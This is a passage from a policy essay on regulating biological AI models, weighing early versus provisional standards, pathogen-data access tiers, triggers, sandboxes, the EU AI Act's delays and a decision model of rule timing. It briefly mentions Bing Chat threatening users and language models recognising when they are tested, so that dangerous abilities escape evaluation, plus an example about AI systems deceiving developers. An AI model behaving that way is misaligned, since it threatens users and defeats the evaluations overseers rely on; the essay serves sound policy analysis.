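Evaluators would test whether a model could help make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity and medicines. Officials would set the thresholds in advance and presume in favour of openness. The rules would apply whoever paid for the research, and evaluators would have to consider how others might alter a model after release. Evo's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but within weeks of its release other scientists had adapted it using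 data on a harmless family of human viruses.

Bloomfield and colleagues thought the United States was a good place to start because 18 of the 20 biological models trained with the most computation had at least one US author. They also expected existing models to show no substantial risk on such tests, so the system they asked for would at first approve nearly every model.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of bioweapons programmes, disagreed, telling Axios that researchers "absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before governments regulate biological models. Mandatory evaluation is one way to gain that understanding, so the two positions are closer than they look. Her objection is stronger against the agency's power to impose restrictions, because using that power well requires tests that predict real danger. Bloomfield and colleagues also wanted validated tests,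 but nobody had yet produced them. Later in 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), where several of them worked, was still urging the US AI Safety Institute to develop a standard set of tests, starting with pandemic-scale risks.

### When a demand for proof becomes an error

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding a high standard of proof can prevent a government from ever obtaining that proof. They had in mind decisions such as the California governor's veto of the AI safety bill SB 1047, when he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". They agree that policy needs evidence, but they think the available evidence is a biased sample of the truth.

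Some of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, which in biology means written knowledge more often than laboratory work. Disasters without precedent leave no data until they happen. Regulators also get much of their information from the companies they regulate. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of evidence in public comments to US agencies, describes the danger as "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

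Casper and colleagues compare current calls for more evidence with the campaigns of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison fits biological risk poorly. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told policymakers that theirs might be. A company could gain from exaggerating the danger, because costly rules keep out smaller rivals. According to CSIS, US Vice President J.D. Vance has voiced that suspicion. The evidence may therefore be biased in either direction. This is a reason to collect better evidence, but it does not show that the true risk is higher than it appears.

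The more useful part of the paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules address the lack of knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

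Such duties would also remove an incentive to leave dangers undocumented. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court may later use the documents against them. If every developer must document its risks, a careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage for doing so.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", and note that large developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. That point does not apply to a university group with no compliance staff. In response to the worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules, they say this would happen because the reports had persuaded policymakers. This is too optimistic, because legislators can add restrictions to an existing register without waiting for the reports. Even so, their argument makes a strong case for early duties to test and report, though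 it does not answer Peppin and colleagues' objection to premature thresholds.

### Disciplining the probabilities

A large enough possible loss seems to justify almost any rule, even when the probability of the loss is very low. The same reasoning could support closing university biology departments, since they also teach skills that an attacker could use. Anyone who argues for a rule from the size of a pandemic therefore has to say how likely the pandemic is and how much the rule would reduce that likelihood.

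Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest modern bioweapon attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. One explanation is that biological weapons work badly for most purposes. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* notes that an attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and that a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable.

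This record lowers the plausible risk without ruling it out. Suppose 250,000 people earned such doctorates over 25 years, all of them had the skill to start a pandemic, and none tried. A statistician could then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 83,000 people like them would try. If AI gave the same skill to 10 million people, that limit would still allow about 120 attempts, though the true number might be zero. The real uncertainty is wider, because most biologists lack the skill, and people who spend years qualifying as scientists may differ from those who would turn to a chatbot. Aum Shinrikyo shows that some groups want these weapons despite their drawbacks.

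The demand for probabilities is a decisive objection to any argument for a broad ban that rests only on how bad a catastrophe would be. It is a much weaker objection to rules that are narrow or impose little burden. Registering a model can be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is very unlikely, but closing a field of research would be justified only if the probability were much higher.

### False confidence

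People may be less careful with a poor standard than with none. Peppin and colleagues objected to mandating tests of doubtful validity, and later findings strengthen their objection. Bengio and colleagues report that many safeguards for biological AI have not been thoroughly tested. They also find that language models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They cannot tell whether existing biological evaluations overstate or understate the risk. A certificate based on such an evaluation could lead a legislator to stop funding better research.

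*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites interviews with 130 people in academia, government, industry and policy, 74% of whom called for clearer governance standards. Such wide demand does not answer this objection, because a clear standard can still measure the wrong thing.

The objection is strongest against certificates and against thresholds that let a developer declare a model safe. It is much weaker against a duty to run specified tests and report the results with their limitations, because a developer who complies is not claiming that the model is safe. Testing a model with its safeguards removed, as Esvelt and colleagues proposed, would also expose one common source of false assurance.

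## The case for provisional standards revised in stages

Opponents of early standards are most convincing on numerical limits, and supporters on testing and reporting. A third position is to start with testing and reporting and leave numerical limits until later. Governments and standards bodies would standardise what they already know and set out how the rest can be changed. They would issue this as a provisional standard, with a planned date or trigger for revision. This approach fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

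Calling a standard provisional doesn't make anyone revise it, so supporters of this position rely on six devices: the order in which a standard's contents are added, the order in which it gains force, tiers of hazard, triggers, review or expiry dates, and sandboxes.

### Measurement before limits

A committee can start with the parts of a standard that require the least knowledge. It first agrees on terms and test methods, then asks developers to report their results, then requires certain procedures, and finally sets numerical limits. The early steps provide evidence for the later ones. For example, if ten developers report results from the same test, the committee can see how much their models differ and which ones a given limit would affect, which would be hard to see if each developer used a different test.

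The US standards institute NIST is trying to speed up drafting with a pilot scheme called "zero drafts". It invites a wide range of people to shape a preliminary text, which then goes to the formal standards committees. A committee that starts from such a text may finish sooner, and people who cannot spare years for committee work get some say. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies could make more use of these drafts, but some civil society groups told them that anything short of full participation would give outsiders little influence. For biological tests, an open draft would also have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

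This sequence can stall. Few people object to shared vocabulary or record-keeping, so a committee could keep refining them for years while developers release models that a limit would have held back. An early definition can also unintentionally determine what a later limit covers. If a committee defines a biological AI model by the data it learned from, a later limit on such models will not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that learned the same skills from textbooks.

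### From guidance to law

A standard can also gain force gradually. It starts as guidance, becomes a condition of funding or insurance, and enters the law only after people have had time to find its mistakes.

Electrical safety in the United States developed in stages, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. No law required manufacturers to follow its standards, but building codes and courts later relied on them. One standard covers a device that cuts the power when it detects a dangerous arc. The laboratory investigated the technology in 1995 and issued the standard in late 1996, and the national electrical code required the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other changes may explain part of the fall.

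Electrical fires are common enough for an insurer to see whether certified equipment causes fewer of them. Pandemics caused by misuse are so rare, if they happen at all, that nobody could check a biological standard this way. Legislators would have to judge one by laboratory tests and near misses.

Funders can set rules before legislators do. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) call for Congress to regulate access to the most sensitive biological data. If Congress cannot act quickly, they want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write the first rules, as it did for research on human subjects and for genetic engineering. They regard this as a stopgap, partly because a funder may be too close to scientists to judge the risks of their work objectively.

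However, a stopgap standard can last for decades. The NIH's rules for genetic engineering date from 1976 and still apply only to institutions that accept its grants. A standard that starts as a funding condition may therefore never become law, which leaves out private companies that don't take the funding.

Legislators can also move too soon. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a law might lock in a standard that is unrelated to risk or easy to game. It describes a compromise in which the government licenses private organisations to audit AI products against standards of their own. If a product passed, courts would presume that its maker had taken reasonable care. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose standard proved poor, which is easier than repealing a statute. But the organisations would depend on developers for business, so they might compete by being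 lenient.

### Tiers of hazard

A single rule for all cases must be either strict enough for the worst ones or light enough for the harmless ones. Tiered rules can be strict where the risk is high and light where it is low, if someone can sort the cases correctly.

The most detailed scheme for AI and biology applies to data. In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities proposed in *Science* that governments limit access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", as Newsmax reported. They would leave most biological data open. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the scheme's five Biosecurity Data Levels in a companion paper. The levels depend on what an AI model could learn from the data and are unrelated to the biosafety levels of physical laboratories.

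| Level | Data it covers | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as which species they infect and whether they can jump to humans | Users prove their identity and log in with a hardware key |
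| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect humans to traits such as how easily they spread and how severe a disease they cause | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of likely pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than natural strains | Screening of users in advance, inside a secure research environment |

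In a secure research environment, approved scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and take away only results that someone has checked. They could not take away models trained on the most hazardous data. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast with Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's authors, estimates the share of biological data under restriction at 1%.

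Some evidence suggests that controlling data would make a difference. When the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The genetic model Evo 2 also did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on human virus sequences, and it became better at predicting other human viruses and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. As with the original Evo, others could undo the developers' decision to leave out data. Controls on new data would not prevent this for sequences that are already public, which the scheme does not try to withdraw.

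Data could be sorted into the wrong level. The levels are based on the assumption that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the scheme would need revision if models can learn enough that way. The definitions are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet define their own levels by what an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They want an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace such phrases with precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities. They also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because NIH committees that control human genetic data can take months.

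Delay would matter most in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the pandemic's first days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But scientists may need to share data to find out whether an outbreak is significant, so the exemption might come too late unless officials can grant it when they only suspect a significant outbreak.

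The *Science* paper called on governments to reassess the restrictions regularly as AI changes. "We don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends," Pannu said. Bloomfield and colleagues would give this task to the board. A fixed date for the first reassessment would make it harder to put off.

Tiers can also apply to AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework that NTI published in January 2026, in which access depends on each tool's level of risk. Such tiers could cover a dangerous model that the data levels would miss because it was trained on old, public data.

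### Triggers

A trigger is a commitment made in advance to adopt a particular safeguard if a particular finding appears. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to a model if it beats existing tools on a stated test. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who thinks the finding will never appear also expects the promise to be little burden.

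The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, discuss an "if-then" approach of this kind in a report on AI and biology. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on that report, says the report treats biological data as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do. A large new dataset could therefore be a trigger before anyone has trained a model on it.

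Triggers work only if people can tell when the finding has appeared. Leading AI companies have voluntary policies that set thresholds of dangerous ability, but observers could reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed them. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, Matteo Pistillo cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, from OpenAI's policy. He wants companies to replace such phrases with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills without which a dangerous ability is impossible. His worked example concerns AI systems that deceive their developers, but a simple biological list might include spotting an error in a laboratory protocol and working out why an experiment failed. A list of such skills would give more warning than a single threshold at the end.

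Pistillo would write the list in two stages. First, AI companies would reach a preliminary agreement on it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He thought this stage could begin at once. Standards bodies such as ISO, IEC, NIST or CEN-CENELEC would then bring in academics and governments, correct the list and publish it as a formal standard. Companies could cite the standard in their policies, and legislators could cite it in laws. SERT, a test of how efficiently computer servers use energy, is a precedent. An industry consortium developed it before it became part of an ISO/IEC standard.

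He considers the objection that experts may never agree on such a list, or may agree only after the technology has changed. He replies that they can start with the parts they agree on and update the rest. This is reasonable for language models, but many biological models come from university groups that do not belong to the forum. Companies that write the first draft might also choose tests that their own models pass.

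Even a precise trigger depends on someone running the test. If the developer runs it and would also bear the cost of the safeguard, it has a reason to test lightly or explain away the result. Pistillo cites a researcher who gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of showing with high confidence that their systems were safe, and thought they were unlikely to pause if they couldn't show this. An independent tester would reduce this problem if it saw the model before release.

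### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date obliges someone to reconsider a standard, while an expiry clause ends it unless someone renews it. If nobody acts, a standard with only a review date stays in force, possibly for decades.

Expiry is therefore the better protection against lock-in, but a useful safeguard can lapse because a legislature was too busy to renew it. If a rule requiring tests of biological models before release lapsed for even three months, developers might publish untested open models, and the damage could be permanent. A committee can reduce this risk by having a weaker duty, such as reporting, take effect when a strict limit expires.

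Reviews can also tighten rules. The AI Act requires regular review of its list of banned practices, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators acted after such systems were already in widespread use. A review of biological safeguards would have to respond to test results instead, because the safeguards are meant to prevent widespread harm.

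### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a few firms try out a rule or product under a regulator's supervision. The regulator learns what compliance costs and which instructions firms misunderstand, and can correct the rule before it applies to everyone.

Sandboxes reveal much less about security. If a safeguard halves the chance of an attack that would otherwise happen once in 50 years, ten firms could go two years without an attack whether or not they used it. Firms that volunteer are also likely to be more careful and better staffed than those that don't, so their costs and mistakes may not be typical. A proposed NIST sandbox for DNA synthesis screening would have the same problems.

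A sandbox also has to open early enough to influence the rule. According to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*, EU legislators postponed the deadline for national AI sandboxes to 2 August 2027. The AI Act's first group of duties for high-risk systems will apply four months later. A country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will have little time to learn from it before firms must comply.

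### Revising at the speed of the technology

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a standard must either change as fast as AI does or stay vague, which is a dilemma for anyone who relies on revision. The paper compares how existing AI standards treat hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention them. It requires organisations to define and document their own ways of checking a system, and it will probably be revised about every five years. AIUC-1, a private standard, prescribes particular safeguards, requires systems to pass outside tests and changes every quarter. Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They disclose this and acknowledge that their standard is more burdensome and "something of a moving target".

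The paper also reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long by the next quarterly revision, and more than 30,000 times as long after five years. The five-year figure is not a realistic forecast, and task length does not measure biological danger. Still, a detailed test written for today's models is unlikely to remain useful for five years.

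A standard could be divided into a stable part, which would set out who must test, when, and who sees the results, and a separate list of tests, which would change as often as necessary. This would suit the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend between formal bodies and faster organisations. But they found that links between standards bodies and government AI safety institutes appeared weak, so somebody would have to build that partnership first.

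Dividing the document creates a legal difficulty, because a law that refers to the list as of a certain date freezes the tests, while one that refers to the latest list lets a technical body change people's legal duties without a vote. The body also has to keep some tasks the same between versions, or nobody will know whether scores rose because models improved or the test became easier. Frequent changes would be hardest on university groups.

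The dilemma is therefore a serious objection to writing detailed tests into a formal standard, but a weaker objection to requiring tests that another body keeps up to date.

### What delayed the European rules

The European Union planned to phase in its AI Act but had to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, employment and critical infrastructure. The delay shows what can happen when a law depends on standards that do not yet exist, though the postponed duties are not rules for biological models.

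The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, traces the delay. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. The Act's final text was not published until July 2024, so the committees spent the first 14 months working from a law that could still change. They missed the April deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

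In late 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it decided that adequate standards and other support were available, and no later than fixed final dates. *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025), an article by the law firm Cooley, pointed out that the proposal had no clear test of adequacy. Companies could not have known when the duties would start. Members of the European Parliament replaced this condition with fixed dates to provide legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

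The amending regulation attributes this postponement partly to late standards, which it says made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and systems for checking conformity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, said the aim was to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" ready first.

Political pressure probably contributed too. A European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) briefing describes the proposal as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive by reducing regulatory burdens. The Commission had announced that drive in February 2025, two months before the first deadline for the standards. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that the US government had raised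 concerns. These sources do not show whether the EU would have postponed the duties if the standards had been ready. But the missing standards gave supporters of delay a strong practical argument, because without a delay companies would have had to comply without the promised guidance.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, began to apply in August 2025, although the Commission had still not requested formal standards for it by October 2026. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards provide. Duties can therefore start without a formal standard if a quicker substitute exists. For biological models, this is a reason to write and try out the test methods before a law depends on them, and to name an interim method in case the formal one is late.

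### An illustrative plan for testing biological models

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers. It combines the devices in a single standard for testing biological AI models before release. All the tests use harmless tasks.

| Stage and force | Duty on developers | Evidence required to advance | Evidence that would loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared method (voluntary guidance) | Use common terms and the same tests when publishing safety results | Five laboratories test the same ten models and rank them in nearly the same order | The laboratories still disagree after two attempts, so the committee withdraws the method |
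| 2. Reporting (condition of funding) | Run the tests, describe the training data and file both confidentially before release | Test scores predict how well the models' designs work in a laboratory, and a sandbox of eight developers finds a typical cost below $20,000 | In 100 reports in a row, no model beats existing tools on sensitive tasks, so only models trained on data from BDL-2 upwards still need reports |
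| 3. Outside review (law covering all developers) | Let an independent evaluator check the results within 30 days, and record the reasons for release | Two evaluators separately confirm that a model beats existing tools by an agreed margin on a sensitive task | Evaluators find no serious error in 50 reviews in a row, so random audits replace routine review |
| 4. Limit (law that expires after three years unless renewed) | Give any model above the limit only to vetted users | No further stage; stricter limits need new laboratory evidence | Scores stop predicting laboratory results, or freely available tools reach the same level, so the model returns to outside review |

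Suppose a university group has trained a model to design enzymes. At stage 2 it spends about $15,000 on tests, files a report and releases the model as planned. At stage 3 it may have to wait up to 30 days for the review. At stage 4 it still releases the model openly, because the model scores well below the limit. If another group's model exceeds the limit, vetted scientists can use it but nobody can download it anonymously. When the limit expires without renewal, outside review is still required.

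The list of tests is separate from the main text. A government institute revises it every six months and keeps a fifth of the tasks unchanged so that it can compare old models with new ones. Governments also have to pay for the laboratory studies at stage 2. Without those studies, the standard would never reach stage 3, and there would appear to be no danger only because nobody had funded the research.

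Loosening a standard should require strong evidence because developers cannot take back an open release. If 100 models were a random sample and none beat existing tools, a statistician could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such models would. Future models will differ from past ones, so the real uncertainty is greater. Models trained on the more sensitive data therefore still need reports after 100 models have failed to beat existing tools.

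The plan's main weakness is that it is slow. If each of the first three stages took two years, the limit would arrive after six, and a dangerous model might appear years earlier. Legislators could address this by giving officials one narrow power at the start. If two government laboratories confirmed an alarming result, officials could delay that model's release for 90 days while others checked the result. Supporters of waiting would object that the tests might not yet predict real danger. But with a short time limit and a right of appeal, a false alarm would delay one model by a few months at most.

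## Weighing the two errors: a model of timing and stringency

Whether to wait, act early or proceed in stages depends on how much harm a rule does if it is too weak or too stringent, how likely each error is, and how easy it is to correct. The small decision model below makes these comparisons explicit. Its numbers are invented, so its thresholds show only which quantities matter and in which direction, and do not estimate any real risk.

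### A single choice

Suppose a government must choose between a strict rule and a light one for a new kind of biological AI model. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, a light rule is too weak and society loses *D* on average, allowing for the chance that nobody ever misuses the technology. If it is harmless, a strict rule is too stringent and society loses *C*, mostly through delayed research and compliance work. In the other two cases the government has chosen correctly, and the loss is zero.

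The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* under the strict rule and *pD* under the light one. The strict rule is better when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If *C* is 1 and *D* is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A government that is 95% sure the technology is harmless should still choose the strict rule, but only by a small margin, because its expected loss is 0.95, compared with 1.00 for the light rule. If the probability of harm is 1%, the light rule is better, with an expected loss of 0.20 compared with 0.99. A large possible loss therefore lowers the probability needed to justify a strict rule.

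### When the rule can change later

Now add a second period, and suppose that everyone learns the truth when it begins. A government that wrongly chose the strict rule can pay *kS* to relax it, or keep it and lose *C* again. It will do whichever is cheaper, so its extra loss is min(*kS*, *C*). A government that wrongly chose the light rule can pay *kL* to tighten it or lose *D* again, so its extra loss is min(*kL*, *D*). The strict rule is now better when *p* exceeds

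(*C* + min(*kS*, *C*)) / (*C* + min(*kS*, *C*) + *D* + min(*kL*, *D*)).

The threshold falls to 1/41, or 2.4%, if a strict rule can be relaxed without loss but a light one is impossible to repair because developers have meanwhile published models that nobody can recall. It rises to 2/22, or 9.1%, if established firms have locked in the strict rule but a light one can be tightened without loss, as might be true for a chatbot that its developer can switch off.

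If both errors are permanent, the threshold is 2/42, or 4.8%, the same as if both were easily corrected. Lock-in is therefore not an argument for waiting, nor irreversible harm an argument for acting early, if the opposite error is equally permanent. Permanence changes the threshold only when one error is harder to undo, relative to its size, than the other.

The difference grows if an uncorrected error lasts longer. If there are ten periods instead of two, and the truth still becomes known after the first, the threshold is about 0.5% when only the light rule cannot be reversed and 33% when only the strict rule cannot be reversed. People who agree on *p*, *C* and *D* could still choose opposite rules because they disagree about how easily governments can reverse each one.

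### Rules between the extremes

A provisional rule might require tests and outside review only for the models that seem most sensitive. Suppose it leaves 30% of *D* in place and imposes 20% of *C*. The table compares this rule with the two extremes over a single period. It also includes a poorly targeted rule that leaves 90% of *D* and imposes 60% of *C*.

| Rule | Loss if the technology is dangerous | Loss if it is harmless | Expected loss when *p* is 5% |
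|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Light | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Provisional | 6 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Badly aimed | 18 | 0.6 | 1.47 |

The provisional rule roughly halves the expected loss, and it beats both extremes whenever *p* is between about 1.4% and 11.8%. The badly aimed rule is worse than either extreme, although it is also nominally a compromise.

The difference comes from how well each rule picks out the dangerous models. A government that restricted 40% of models, chosen by lottery, would on average impose 40% of *C* and leave 60% of *D*, which add up to 100%. A rule between the extremes can be the best choice only if its two shares add up to less than 100%, meaning it picks out dangerous models better than a lottery would. The provisional rule's shares add up to 50%, and the badly aimed rule's add up to 150%. A compute threshold that covers large enzyme models but misses a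 small virus model could easily be badly aimed too, and changing its timing would not fix that.

If the provisional rule stays unchanged for two periods, its expected loss doubles to 0.98, slightly worse than the 0.95 from a strict rule that the government relaxes at no cost as soon as it learns the technology is harmless.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in environmental policy. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land irreversibly when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

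The small model can reproduce their result. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which nobody can later withdraw. Each year of use brings society a benefit of 1 if the model is harmless and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous, and *p* is 3%. A year of use is then worth 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 on average. Publishing now is worth 0.74 over two years, so it looks better than waiting a year and then publishing without having learned anything, which would be worth only 0.37.

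But suppose that research during that year will reveal whether the model is harmless. The developer can then wait for the result and publish only if it is, which is worth 0.97 on average. Holding back is now the better choice, and the chance to learn has raised its value by 0.60. Arrow and Fisher called this gain *quasi-option value*. Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it is never negative, because better information cannot make the best available choice worse on average. It also does not depend on risk aversion.

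Publishing now can be the better choice even when holding back has a positive option value. At a *p* of 2%, publishing now is worth 1.16 and holding back is worth 0.98, so the developer should publish even though publishing is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

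Arrow and Fisher's proof also covers a simple case, in which benefits rise in proportion to the area developed and the best choice is all or nothing. For more general choices, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only under certain conditions. Few studies estimate the value of the option to wait. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes one on tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which this value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

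Regulation can itself be irreversible, since firms cannot recover what they spend on complying. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, examines both kinds of irreversibility together. In his invented example, a pollution policy costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should adopt it at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether the damage per ton is high or low. Waiting is better by $87 million, because the government may find that it does not need the policy.

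Small changes reverse this result. Adopting the policy now would be better by $98 million if the government could recover 90% of the cost when it abandoned the policy, or by $162 million if the pollution disappeared half as fast. These changes correspond to a lower *kS* and a higher *kL*, respectively.

Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When he widened the range of possible damage but kept the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. The government regrets acting only if the damage turns out to be low, and the wider range makes that regret larger. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to act early. However, pollution in his example accumulates gradually, so a government that waited ten years would face more of it but no sudden catastrophe.

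### Learning in the laboratory and learning through use

All these results depend on how the information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without developing the land and information that only development provides. Botanists can leave a forest alone while they study whether its plants have medical uses. An oil company usually has to drill to find out how much oil there is. If only development provides the information, the case for some development is stronger.

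Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because of this distinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how many industries use the technology. The planner in their model seeks the best average outcome for society. The technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some industries cannot stop using it, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

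The planner should adopt such a technology slowly at first and faster once a disaster seems unlikely. In the model's main numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Faster growth leads to slower adoption because the possible damage grows too, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the benefits still to come.

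The timetable is so long partly because the absence of disasters provides little evidence about the risk. Under the model's assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability only from 20% to about 8%. Anyone who proposes waiting should therefore have in mind a faster way to learn about the risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the most hazardous industries until a set date and let the others use it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though that term usually refers to supervised trials and their version is closer to sorting industries by hazard. The regulator would need to know in advance roughly where the damage would be greatest. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and that faster adoption could become optimal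 if regulation can prevent misuse.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology, so nothing is learned if nobody uses it. He compares this with learning in a laboratory, which requires no adoption. He calls a planner who would adopt the technology on present evidence an optimist, and one who would not a pessimist.

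| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, while pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists change nothing |

Each entry describes how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. A pessimist may accept an expected loss at first because the trial could show that the technology is safe. In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

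Gans was writing mainly about harms that a government can observe and respond to, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for faster adoption also applies to some hosted chatbots, because the developer can see how people try to misuse them and tighten the safeguards. It applies poorly to openly released biological models, because their release is irreversible and the evidence of harm from use might be an outbreak. Laboratory tests with harmless substitutes are a safer way to learn about *D*. But developers and regulators learn much of what they know about *C* through use, since a laboratory test cannot show how many research projects a rule would delay.

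### What the model leaves out

The small model assumes that the government learns the truth in the second period whichever rule it chose. In practice, a strict rule may stop the research that would show it to be unnecessary. The freedom to relax the rule is then worth little, and in the case where only the light rule cannot be corrected later, the threshold goes back up from 2.4% to 4.8%. A strict rule that lets vetted scientists keep studying the restricted AI models would avoid part of this problem.

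The model holds *D* fixed, but attackers can respond to a rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists such reactions among the features that make new technologies hard to regulate. Suppose half of the harm that the provisional rule would have prevented occurs anyway because attackers switch to tools it doesn't cover. The rule then leaves 65% of *D* instead of 30%, and its expected loss rises from 0.49 to 0.84. A strict rule would also fail to prevent some harm, so its true loss if the technology is dangerous is not zero.

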